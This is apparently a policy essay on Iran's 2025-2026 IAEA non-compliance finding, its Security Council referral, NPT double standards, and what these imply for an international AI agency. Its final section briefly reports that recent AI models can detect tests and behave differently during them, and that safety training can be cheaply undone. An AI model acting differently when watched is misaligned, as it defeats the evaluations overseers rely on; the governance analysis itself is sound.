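Supporters of the strikes can cite real results. Iran was enriching to 60 percent at two plants in June 2025, and the Agency has seen no sign of repairs at either since. Years of sanctions had not stopped Iran's enrichment, and even the JCPOA allowed it to continue. Swan reports in *Trump calls Iran war's political toll a 'small price to pay'* that on 4 December 2026 Trump defended the 2026 war as a way to keep nuclear weapons from Iran's government.

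However, a state that already has highly enriched uranium could finish enriching it for a bomb in a small hidden plant with a modest number of centrifuges. Before the attacks on Iran, inspectors regularly visited its enrichment plants and would probably have noticed missing uranium within weeks. Now the warning would have to come from satellites and spies. American and Israeli intelligence has penetrated Iran deeply and might well detect an attempt to move the material, but other governments would have to accept the findings on trust, as they were asked to do over Iraq in 2003.

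The strikes also gave Iran an argument for keeping inspectors away. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026) told the Board that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". He cited treaty law rules that excuse a state when performance becomes impossible or circumstances change fundamentally, and pointed out that the Agency had withdrawn its own staff for safety reasons.

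This argument has some merit for a collapsed tunnel or during an air raid. But it does not explain why Iran could not send a written report on where its uranium was, which its safeguards agreement requires and which it could provide without putting inspectors at risk. In November, four Western governments also said that Grossi saw no current technical obstacle to visiting the bombed sites (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

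Iran's more practical objection is that the Agency would pass information to the countries that attacked Iran, The Jerusalem Post reports. Iran has even accused the Agency of helping with the attacks. Grossi told The National (2025) and other reporters that he "vigorously" rejected the accusation, and Iran has published no proof of it. But an accurate declaration of where the uranium is stored would help anyone planning to bomb it, so the threat of more strikes makes honest reporting riskier for Iran.

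It is harder to establish whether the attacks have made Iran want a bomb more. Iraq's response to Osirak suggests that they could, and Iranian leaders can see that nobody has bombed North Korea since it tested nuclear weapons. But Syria did not respond as Iraq did, and Iran remains in the NPT and denies wanting nuclear weapons.

Trump said in his December speech that he might soon resume large-scale strikes, and Israeli officials were urging him to. More bombing could destroy buildings that Iran has not repaired, but someone would still have to go in and measure the uranium to confirm what has happened to it.

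## Iran's second referral and a divided Council in 2026

The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel's first strikes. It was the first such finding against Iran since 2005. Nineteen members voted for it, 11 abstained, and Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, according to diplomats quoted by MyJoyOnline. The Board waited almost fifteen months before reporting the finding to the Security Council.

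### What the Board found

The finding stemmed from work that Iran had hidden decades earlier. Inspectors had detected particles of processed uranium at undeclared sites. Rafael Grossi, the Director General, concluded that three of these sites (Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad) had belonged to a secret, organised programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment from that programme at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018. It then moved the items, and the Agency does not know where they went. The Agency also could not account for some of the uranium Iran had used in laboratory experiments between 1995 and 2000. Iran maintained that it had declared everything required.

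In the resolution, which the IAEA published the same day, the Board found that Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate over this undeclared work was non-compliance under Article XII.C of the Statute. It also found that the Agency was "not able to verify" that Iran had diverted no material, the test in paragraph 19 of the standard safeguards agreement, and that Grossi's inability to give an assurance that the programme was peaceful raised questions for the Security Council. But the Board put off deciding "the timing and content" of its report to the Council until a later meeting. DW reported that Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges at Fordow.

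### One finding or two?

Arms Control Today, the Arms Control Association's magazine, later dated the finding to June 2026 and attributed it to Iran's refusal to let inspectors into the bombed sites. bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) refers to findings in both years.

The Board's resolutions from 2025 and 2026 contain only one finding of non-compliance by Iran. In June 2025 the Board "finds" that Iran's failures constitute non-compliance. Its resolution of 10 June 2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA (2026)), only "recalls" that finding and cites the same 2025 report by Grossi. The Board had also recalled the finding in a resolution of November 2025 (IAEA (2025)), which nobody counts as a separate finding.

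The June 2026 resolution widened the complaint. The Board regretted that Iran had not remedied its non-compliance, and it now counted among Iran's failures not providing information about, or access to, its declared uranium, which inspectors had been unable to verify for a year. Arms Control Today was therefore right that the bombed sites had become part of the case, but they were not the ground for the finding.

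### Five meetings without a referral

The United States, Britain, France and Germany sponsored all of these resolutions. In a joint statement published by the UK government, they said the Board had held back its report to the Security Council in June, September and November 2025 and in March and June 2026, each time to give Iran another chance to cooperate.

Support for the sponsors grew during the wait. The Board passed its November 2025 resolution by 19 votes to three with 12 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association. The June 2026 resolution got 21 votes and the September referral got 23, with three against each time. The Board's membership changes only once a year, after the General Conference in September, so the same governments cast all three votes, and a net four of them moved from abstaining to voting in favour.

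Iran's conduct over the summer probably helped persuade them. The sponsors pointed out that Iran had not let inspectors into any nuclear facility in the three months after the June resolution.

### The referral of 9 September

China, Russia and Niger voted against the referral and eight members abstained. Another member could not vote because it had not paid its dues, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The Board asked Grossi to send the new resolution, two earlier ones and his latest report to all the Agency's members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. It told him to keep reporting on Iran before each quarterly Board meeting and to pass those reports to the Security Council. It also called on Iran to remedy its non-compliance and enter talks without preconditions.

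The sponsors said the resolution had "one narrow purpose", to carry out the Board's mandatory duty under the Statute. Article XII.C does require a report, but the Statute sets no deadline, and the Board had put the report off at five meetings with the sponsors' agreement. Reporting in September 2026 was therefore a political choice, and the sponsors would have been more candid to defend it as one.

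### "Currently impossible"

Gulf Daily News' *IAEA reports Tehran to UN Security Council* notes that Iran had threatened to retaliate if the resolution passed. Iran's main answer, though, was that nobody could carry out inspections during a war. Reza Najafi, its ambassador to the Agency, said that Iran had neither stopped nor suspended its safeguards obligations, but that "performance is currently impossible" under continuing military operations. The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’* also quotes a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, who complained that Iran's enemies had attacked its safeguarded sites and were now using the resulting disruption as a pretext for a resolution.

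In the week of the vote, the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, objected that the Board had demanded compliance without acknowledging the attacks. The Board's June resolution had not mentioned them either.

But Baghaei also claimed that Iran had never been in non-compliance, because the supposed violations all resulted from the attacks. The attacks cannot explain the Board's finding, which came the day before they began and concerned conduct going back to 2019. His argument applies only to the later complaint about declared uranium, and Bushehr weakens it even there, because Iran has let inspectors into that power reactor since reporting attacks on its site.

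President Masoud Pezeshkian gave a different condition on 24 September, telling Fox News that Iran would accept verification only as part of a diplomatic agreement. The two conditions are compatible, since an agreement would presumably end the bombing. But Pezeshkian treated access as something Iran could trade, whereas its safeguards agreement requires access whether or not Iran gets anything in return.

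### A committee without a chair

When the old sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025, so did the Security Council's sanctions committee, named after resolution 1737, and its website, according to a United Nations meeting record from June 2026. But Russia and China, which deny that the sanctions returned, would not let the committee appoint a chair or do any work.

The committee is supposed to report to the Council every 90 days. In March 2026 the United States, which held the Council's presidency, called a meeting on Iran at which the Council should have heard such a report. Russia and China tried to block the meeting but lost by 11 votes to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* reports that the American delegate urged other members to press Russia and China about the committee's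 vacant chair.

Colombia, the Council's president in June, also needed a procedural vote to hold a meeting. The meeting ended without any outcome, according to Tabnak's *UNSC meeting on nuclear issue as ‘another display of hypocrisy’*. Iran's UN mission said afterwards that the committee had no legal basis.

The referral did not ease the deadlock. On 10 September, the day after the Board's vote, Kossaify (2026) reported in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* that China and Russia had again rejected the sanctions committee's legitimacy. An American envoy said Washington would consult its partners about other ways to strengthen the sanctions.

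### The vetoes of 17 September

A week later the United States asked the Council to renew the mandate of the panel of experts that monitors the sanctions. Snapback had restored both the sanctions and the panel, but only the panel's mandate expires, so extending it for another year required an ordinary resolution. Eleven members voted in favour, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed it. According to Enikos' *ΟΗΑ*, a Greek news report, the vetoes ended this form of monitoring but left the sanctions in force.

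The North Korea panel had closed in much the same way in 2024, except that China abstained. There was less room for a bargain over Iran. Russia had accepted that the North Korean sanctions were valid and wanted an expiry date for them, but it regards the Iranian sanctions as void. Its ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, could therefore argue that a panel to monitor them had no legal basis. He said Russia and China had urged Washington not to put the draft to a vote, and that Washington had chosen confrontation.

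France's ambassador, Jérôme Bonnafont, said his government would look for other ways to ensure that states applied the sanctions. One possibility was a team like the one eleven states had formed for North Korea. On the day of the vetoes, the United States imposed its own sanctions on two companies it accused of using cryptocurrency to give sanctioned Iranian organisations access to the financial system.

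### The meeting of 27 October

The Council met to discuss the referral itself on 27 October, at the request of Western members and Bahrain. Russia and China objected to the meeting but lost by the usual 11 votes to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. The veto does not apply to such a vote, as even the hardline Iranian newspaper Kayhan explained in *نشست شورای امنیت سازمان ملل در پی ارجاع پرونده ایران از آژانس* (2026).

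Another Council meeting on Iran in 2026 went ahead with eleven votes, the same number that had not been enough to keep a panel of experts on 17 September. The United Nations' *Non-proliferation* record of the meeting lists the eleven members that voted to hold it as Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Denmark, France, Greece, Latvia, Liberia, Panama, the United Kingdom and the United States.

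Grossi told the Council that his inspectors had been available to return "for many months now". Iran had not given them what they needed at either the facilities the strikes had hit or the undamaged ones, except at Bushehr, where inspectors were working at the time. Iran was also helping to arrange delivery of equipment to check used fuel there before it moved to a new store, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access to verify* (2026).

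Iran's ambassador, Amir Saeid Iravani, accused the Council of double standards because it had not responded to the American and Israeli strikes (Vesti.bg's *МААЕ поиска незабавен достъп до ядрените съоръжения на Иран*). The Council had adopted no resolution on the referral by early December.

The Agency's Board took up the case again in November, when Western governments pressed Iran to let inspections resume at sites other than Bushehr.

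### The contrast with 2006

| | First referral | Second referral |
|---|---|---|
| Non-compliance finding | 24 September 2005: 22 for, 1 against, 12 abstaining | 12 June 2025: 19 for, 3 against, 11 abstaining |
| Referral | 4 February 2006: 27 for, 3 against, 5 abstaining | 9 September 2026: 23 for, 3 against, 8 abstaining |
| Time from finding to referral | 133 days | 454 days |
| Russia and China on the Board | Abstained on the finding, voted for the referral | Voted against both |
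| Time from referral to first Council resolution | 177 days | No resolution by early December 2026 |
| Russia and China in the Council | Softened the resolutions, then voted for them | Opposed holding a meeting and vetoed the panel's renewal |

The Board's votes were similar in the two cases. Russia and China account for most of the difference in the Security Council. In 2006 they used the threat of a veto to bargain over the terms of new resolutions. In 2026 they rejected the existing sanctions, so there was little to bargain over. The war must have made agreement harder too, because one of the referral's four sponsors was bombing Iran.

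Iran also had more to lose from a referral in 2006, when it was under no UN sanctions. By September 2026, most Council members considered the old sanctions already back in force, and any new ones would need Russian and Chinese consent.

### Legal record or empty gesture?

The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, told the Board that the Statute required the referral and that the Board's credibility depended on it. The sponsors also hoped that debates in New York would show how many governments wanted Iran to comply.

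Russia, China and Iran replied in a joint statement that the referral "lacks a legal basis" and risked politicising a technical matter. Iranian state broadcaster Press TV went further in *New resolution and UNSC referral show IAEA continues to be weaponized* (2026), describing the referral as a Western attempt to pressure Iran that damaged the Agency's independence.

The legal objection is weak, because the Board had made a finding and the Statute says it must report one. A better criticism is that the referral changed very little. As its sponsors acknowledged, the Council had already been receiving Grossi's reports on Iran since November 2025, when the Board ordered that they be sent. The referral has also had no visible effect as pressure so far. Iran's terms for inspections have not changed since the vote, although three months in the middle of a war is too little to judge by.

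The referral is more valuable as a legal record. The Board's finding rests on Iran's safeguards agreement, so it stands even if Russia and China are right that snapback was void. The finding is also now before the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. If Russia and China both drop their opposition, the Security Council can act without waiting for the IAEA Board. The long delay made the record less valuable, because the next government in breach can cite that delay when asking the Board for more time.

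## Whether nuclear-armed states can fairly enforce nonproliferation

The United States was bombing Iran when it co-sponsored Iran's referral in September 2026. Russia, which voted against the referral, was importing North Korean weapons at the time, in breach of an embargo it had voted for. Both countries have thousands of nuclear warheads and can veto any Council action on Iran, and the NPT requires neither to accept the inspections that Iran is refusing.

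Beyond hypocrisy, critics object that the five states the NPT recognises as nuclear powers can also veto enforcement, so they judge others under a rule that does not apply to them and can protect their friends from it. Political theorists call such power domination when the people subject to it cannot effectively challenge or overrule it. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated the IAEA system "strained" by this test, partly because the five keep weapons that they deny to others. This is one analyst's rating, and Rost also called the system's accountability strong.

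### The promise to disarm

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, according to UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. The five countries that qualify let inspectors into some civilian plants, but they choose which ones. Any amendment needs the votes of all five, so the other parties cannot end the exemption without their consent.

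In return, Article VI commits every member to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. NTI's *Understanding the Text of the Treaty* describes the disarmament commitment as vague and without a clear timeline. The International Court of Justice read the obligation more strictly in a nonbinding 1996 opinion, which held unanimously that states must also "bring to a conclusion" negotiations leading to nuclear disarmament, according to *Annex V ICJ Advisory Opinion* (2015).

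A state that hides uranium may have to answer to inspectors, the Board and the Council, but no inspectors check compliance with Article VI, the treaty's disarmament clause. The conferences that review the treaty every five years work by consensus, so any of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states can block criticism of itself. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested nuclear bombs, sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan proceeded, because only those three had accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. In 2016 the Court dismissed all three cases, ruling that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it.

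The table gives estimates of usable warheads from Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*. It leaves out retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

| State | January 2025 | January 2026 | Position under the NPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 | Recognised nuclear power |
| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 | Recognised nuclear power |
| China | 600 | 620 | Recognised nuclear power |
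| France | 290 | 290 | Recognised nuclear power |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | Recognised nuclear power |
| India | 180 | 190 | Never joined |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | Never joined |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | Never joined |
| North Korea | 50 | 60 | Announced its withdrawal in 2003 |

The Security Council's five permanent members can point out that the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,200 now, including retired ones. The United States and Russia made nearly all of that reduction. But the total is still falling only because those two countries are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number of usable warheads rose by about 130 in 2025, though part of that rise comes from a revised estimate of Russia's stock.

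New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. The next month President Emmanuel Macron said he had ordered more warheads for France, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

The NPT's review conference in spring 2026 ended without an agreed document, for the third time in a row. Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the immediate cause was a sentence saying that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons, which the United States insisted on and Iran refused. During the negotiations, however, the five recognized nuclear-weapon states had worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, leaving a call for "constructive dialogue". Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further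 away* (2026) blames both the Iran war and the five states' resistance to serious disarmament talks.

Each government could blame another for the lack of disarmament talks. The United States said it had proposed arms control talks among all five. China replied that it had "no interest" in a proposal it saw as shifting responsibility away from the country with the largest arsenal. Russia had offered to respect the New START limits for another year. It would be difficult to prove in court that any one of them had breached Article VI, since the article requires negotiations and each can say it offered some. Collectively, though, they are not holding the disarmament negotiations they promised.

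### Israel, India and Pakistan

Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the NPT, so they did not break it by building nuclear weapons. Iran's legal position is different because it joined and accepted the treaty's obligations, but this difference rewards the states that stayed out. Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995* records an early complaint from members without nuclear weapons that outsiders could import nuclear goods without putting all their peaceful facilities under safeguards.

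The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 rule on full safeguards closed most of that gap, and the NPT's members endorsed the rule in 1995. In September 2008 the suppliers exempted India from it. The United States had pressed hard for the exemption, and Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to agree.

India agreed to separate its civilian and military plants and to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards. It also repeated its promise not to test. Supporters argued, correctly, that inspectors would see more of India's industry than before, and that India, unlike Pakistan, had not let its technology spread. Critics objected that India could now run its civilian reactors on imported uranium and save its own for bombs. India also kept its nuclear weapons while receiving the trade that the NPT offers to states that give them up.

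Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it, largely because of A.Q. Khan's black market. China sold it more reactors anyway, saying they were covered by an agreement it made before joining the suppliers' group. After India and Pakistan tested bombs in May 1998, the Security Council condemned both and called on them to stop their weapons programmes, but imposed no sanctions. The United States imposed its own and lifted most of them in 2001, when it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

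Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. In 1981 the Security Council called on it to put its facilities under IAEA safeguards, but never followed up. In 2009 the IAEA's General Conference voted 49 to 45 to ask Israel to join the NPT, and later draft resolutions on the subject failed.

Israel and its supporters answer that it faces governments that deny its right to exist, and that regional peace has to come before disarmament. This may explain why Israel wants nuclear weapons, but other states with dangerous neighbours could say the same, and the NPT makes no exception for states under threat. It also does not explain why the United States has protected Israel from even modest diplomatic pressure. In 2015 the United States blocked the NPT review conference's final document over a proposed meeting on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

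### Permanent members as violators

The NPT exempts the five permanent members from its ban on nuclear weapons, and other states agreed to that when they signed it. But neither the NPT nor the UN Charter exempts a permanent member from an arms embargo or from the limits on self-defence. The conduct of Russia and the United States since 2023 therefore seems to me a stronger ground for complaint than the size of their arsenals.

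The two cases differ because Russia broke a Council order, while the United States made a weak claim of self-defence. In both cases the veto prevents the Council from responding. Iran's ambassador called the Council's October 2026 meeting "an established double standard", according to NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access*.

A government that breaks its safeguards agreement is still in breach even if its accuser has broken some other rule, so none of this excuses Iran for failing to account for its uranium. But a state deciding whether to help enforce the agreement can reasonably ask whether the accuser would accept the same treatment.

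### Why other states accept the bargain

Most states without nuclear weapons worry more about their neighbours than about the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT. Japan and South Korea, for example, each benefit from the other having no bomb, and would lose that benefit if the treaty collapsed, however unfair it is. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. *No Consensus, Again* (Bandarra, 2026) credits the treaty with a central role in preventing proliferation but notes that disarmament has proved far more difficult.

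This gives such states a good reason to want enforcement. It does not release the five nuclear-weapon states from Article VI, because the other members are still owed what they were promised, even if they benefit from the treaty.

Defenders of the treaty also appeal to consent. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, after which its members had to choose whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. On 11 May 1995 they extended it indefinitely, without a vote, because a majority plainly favoured doing so. They could have chosen fixed periods and made each renewal depend on progress towards disarmament.

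But the conference adopted the extension as part of a package that included disarmament goals and a resolution, sponsored by Britain, Russia and the United States, calling for a Middle East without weapons of mass destruction. Neither was a legal condition of the extension, but Arab governments in particular had treated the resolution as a condition of their agreement. Once they had given up the power to let the treaty lapse, they had little means of getting the resolution carried out.

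The most practical defence of the veto is that nobody can enforce anything against a great power that refuses. The veto was meant to keep the great powers in the UN and stop the organisation from going to war with one of them. It was not meant to protect nuclear privilege, since governments signed the Charter three weeks before the first nuclear test. This defence makes a much stronger case for letting a permanent member block action against itself than for letting it protect Syria, Iran or Israel, where enforcement need not mean a war between great powers.

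### Does unfairness reduce compliance?

Governments often say that double standards influence their votes, but they would have reason to say so even if their real motives were commercial or political. The Board's votes on Iran offer a partial test. If resentment of double standards decided votes, the sponsors should have lost support after the American attacks of 2026. Instead, they gained support among the same governments between November 2025 and September 2026. Iran's refusal to admit inspectors apparently mattered more. Some of the members that still abstained may have had fairness in mind, but their votes alone don't show this.

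The record on sanctions supports the same conclusion. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team estimates that nearly all the North Koreans still working abroad in violation of the Security Council's ban are in China and Russia. Both countries helped write the sanctions and are exempt from the NPT's ban on nuclear weapons, so resentment of nuclear privilege cannot explain these violations. Turkey, by contrast, voted against sanctions on Iran in 2010 but still froze Iranian assets when the sanctions returned in 2025.

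There is better evidence that unfairness makes it harder to strengthen the rules. Egypt has refused to accept the Additional Protocol as long as Israel stays outside the NPT. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out any extension of the treaty's restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Brazil also wanted to protect its enrichment technology and nuclear submarine project, so the lack of progress on disarmament may not have been its only reason.

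Scholarly work on the question is limited. In 2012 the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf examined the supposed link between disarmament and nonproliferation and found reason to expect a modest effect. That seems about right for the hardest cases. Iraq, North Korea and Syria had enemies to fear and ambitions of their own, and a smaller American arsenal would probably not have changed their plans. The effect should be larger on governments that do not want a bomb but must decide how much inspection to accept and how much trade to give up.

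### The 2017 prohibition treaty

Some governments responded to the inaction of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states by writing a treaty that applies the same rules to every country. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans developing, testing, possessing, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons. It was adopted in July 2017 and took effect in January 2021, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. A nuclear-armed state can join if it destroys its weapons first or accepts a deadline and a verified plan for destroying them.

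By December 2026 the treaty had 75 parties, and another 26 states had signed but not ratified it. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the treaty's first review conference, which ended on 4 December. The treaty does not bind states that stay out of it, so it has not removed any warheads.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons offers no new way to enforce nonproliferation. It has no inspectorate of its own and relies on IAEA safeguards for members without nuclear weapons. Members can agree to refer a dispute to the International Court of Justice, but the treaty gives them no power to impose sanctions. Critics feared that it would draw states away from the NPT. So far its parties have stayed in both treaties and describe them as complementary, which suggests that frustration with the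 five NPT nuclear-weapon states has led other states to negotiate treaties rather than build nuclear weapons.

### Restraining the veto

Abolishing the veto would require an amendment to the UN Charter, which all five permanent members would have to ratify. Reformers have therefore focused on persuading the five to use it less. In 2015 France and Mexico proposed that permanent members voluntarily refrain from vetoes in cases of mass atrocity. Under a code of conduct from the same year, all Council members would refrain from voting against credible action to stop such crimes. More than 100 governments support each text, and France and Britain have signed the code. China, Russia and the United States have not joined either one, and neither covers nuclear violations.

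In April 2022 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a rule requiring a debate after every veto, whatever the subject. Liechtenstein proposed the rule, and the United States, Britain and France co-sponsored it. The first such debate was about the vetoes China and Russia cast on North Korea that May. Having to explain their vetoes did not stop Russia from closing the North Korea panel in 2024, or both countries from blocking the Iran panel in September 2026.

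The Assembly can go further under Uniting for Peace, a procedure it adopted in 1950. When a veto prevents the Council from acting on a threat to peace, the Assembly can recommend collective measures, including sanctions. States may ignore a recommendation, but those that want to act would have the backing of a large majority, not just of Washington and its allies.

A proposal by Pierre Goldschmidt, the Agency's former head of safeguards, is better suited to nuclear cases. He wanted the Council to decide in advance, under Chapter VII, that any state the IAEA finds in non-compliance must give inspectors much wider access. The permanent members would have to agree only once, before they knew whose ally would next be found in non-compliance. They accepted such a commitment with snapback, but only for one country and for ten years, in exchange for a deal that all five wanted. They have shown no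 interest in a general version.

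## What this implies for an international AI agency

Since 2023, researchers, companies and officials have proposed an international agency for artificial intelligence modelled on the IAEA. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, published in May 2023, proposed an authority over every project above a set level of capability or computing power. The authority could inspect AI systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely a company deployed a system. The power to restrict deployment goes beyond the IAEA's powers, since the IAEA cannot order a state to close a plant. But the proposed powers include no penalty for a government that ignores the authority or shields a company from it.

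Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, treats access as a key ingredient. Inspectors would know where the biggest data centres are, and would check that no chips had gone missing and that nobody had carried off a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) on a thumb drive. This access would produce findings, as the IAEA's does, but someone would still have to act on them.

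### Penalties in the proposals

In 2023 Robert Trager and co-authors proposed enforcing AI standards through trade. Their International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions rather than companies, so a government that failed to regulate its developers would lose its certificate. Other states would refuse to import products that relied on AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to sell that country specialised hardware.

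*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would set standards and monitor the companies and data centres that train the largest models. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, member states would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country not found compliant, much as nuclear suppliers withhold goods from states without full safeguards. A country could regain access by correcting the problem. Belfield thinks the threat of losing access would work because chips become outdated within years or even months, so no country can stockpile enough to stay at the frontier.

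The most detailed text is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work on AI that surpasses people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require monitoring of those above 10²². An Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, would approve inspections of suspected sites and rule on violations. It could require a violator to give up hardware, and it could call for sanctions or recommend military action.

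The Council's active decisions need consensus. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own data centres and, on a natural reading, a finding against itself. The drafters compare their Council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but the Board can find a state in breach even if that state objects. In this respect their Council is more like the UN Security Council, except that two countries have vetoes instead of five.

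The draft compensates by letting each party act alone. A state with credible evidence of a forbidden project may take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in an emergency, it should first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards.

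Scher and colleagues justify this as self-defence and list the bombing of Iran in June 2025 among their precedents. That precedent is awkward because the legal case for the strikes was weak and inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium afterwards. A treaty also could not give its parties the right to attack a country that never joined, because the UN Charter overrides other treaties.

The draft has better withdrawal rules than the NPT. A departing state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips. The NPT requires only three months' notice, and North Korea kept its reactor and reprocessing plant after announcing its withdrawal. But if a state refused to hand over its chips, other states would again have to rely on pressure or force.

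Some proposals from 2026 stay closer to the IAEA's procedure. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, would give a violator time to correct the problem, then suspend its certification, and finally refer the case to a higher body, which could lead to export controls. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) warns that veto holders can shield themselves and their allies, and recommends designing an AI system to prevent this. Its equivalent of referral is to have research funders make grants conditional on compliance, which might discipline a university but not a defence ministry.

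*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) accepts that an "IAEA for AI" would have no independent power to enforce its rules. It also discusses the Financial Action Task Force, whose members agree on standards against money laundering and review one another's compliance. The Task Force publishes a list of countries with serious failings, and foreign banks then treat business from those countries with more suspicion. It does not need the Security Council for this, but the pressure depends on those banks caring about the list.

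*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) credits the IAEA with "balancing enforceability and collaboration", which overstates the agency's enforcement power. It also recommends learning from the World Trade Organization (WTO), which is a better model for penalties. A WTO panel's ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it, and the winner can eventually get permission to retaliate with tariffs. But governments found a way around WTO rulings too. From December 2019 the appeals body could not hear cases because the United States refused to approve new judges, so a losing government could block a ruling by appealing.

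### Has the IAEA model already failed?

Days after OpenAI's post, Mike Watson of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, attacked the idea in a newspaper column, *IAEA AI Model Has Already Failed*. He argued that if those who fear an AI catastrophe are right and choose an IAEA-style solution, "then we're already doomed".

Belfield replies that most assessments consider the IAEA remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring for non-compliance. This is a fair defence of the inspectors. In 1992 they used a few samples to detect that North Korea's declaration was false, and in 2003 they, unlike Washington, were right about Iraq. But Belfield's list of successes doesn't include punishment, where the system has been weakest.

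Accountability, in the definition Rost uses, requires that someone be able to see what an actor does, make the actor justify it before a competent body, and impose consequences if the justification is inadequate. The IAEA does the first two fairly well when a state admits its inspectors, but not the third.

Whether this record would be good enough for AI depends on how much harm one violation could do. The nuclear system failed to stop North Korea from getting the bomb, but far fewer states have it than President Kennedy feared. If advanced AI is dangerous in a similar way, slowing its spread would be worth a great deal even with some failures. Scher and colleagues reject that standard because they believe a single superintelligent system, built anywhere, could kill everyone. On their premise, a system with the IAEA's record would be hopeless, and Watson would be right, though he may not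 share that premise.

### Where the comparison holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses across the whole economy, that private companies develop it, that software is hard to detect, and that experts disagree about the risks. Hatz answers that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also instructive.

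The objection about software applies less to training than to use. A company that trains a leading model needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and inspectors can look for both. Once training ends, anyone can copy the weights. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents. An agency that controlled chips could do little about such copies.

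Testing a finished model is also harder than measuring uranium because, as Rost notes, recent AI models can detect a test and behave differently during it. Some violations would require no new training. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) gives the example of a government that tells an advanced system to develop new biological weapons or cyberweapons.

The veto could also block enforcement for an international AI agency that relied on the Security Council. The United States and China host the leading AI developers, and both are permanent members of the Council. Gomes reports that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15 percent. The most likely serious violators could therefore veto action against themselves, whereas in nuclear cases a permanent member was usually protecting another country.

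In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, with another exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither arrangement gives one country a right to inspect the other.

Nuclear history suggests that a stronger agreement would require rival powers to share an interest in it. Hatz summarises an argument that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw an attempt to lock in American dominance, while the NPT succeeded only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop the further spread of nuclear weapons. China could likewise see a chip agreement among American allies as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Belfield recognises this problem but thinks an agency without China is the more likely outcome. He adds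 that his proposed agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips.

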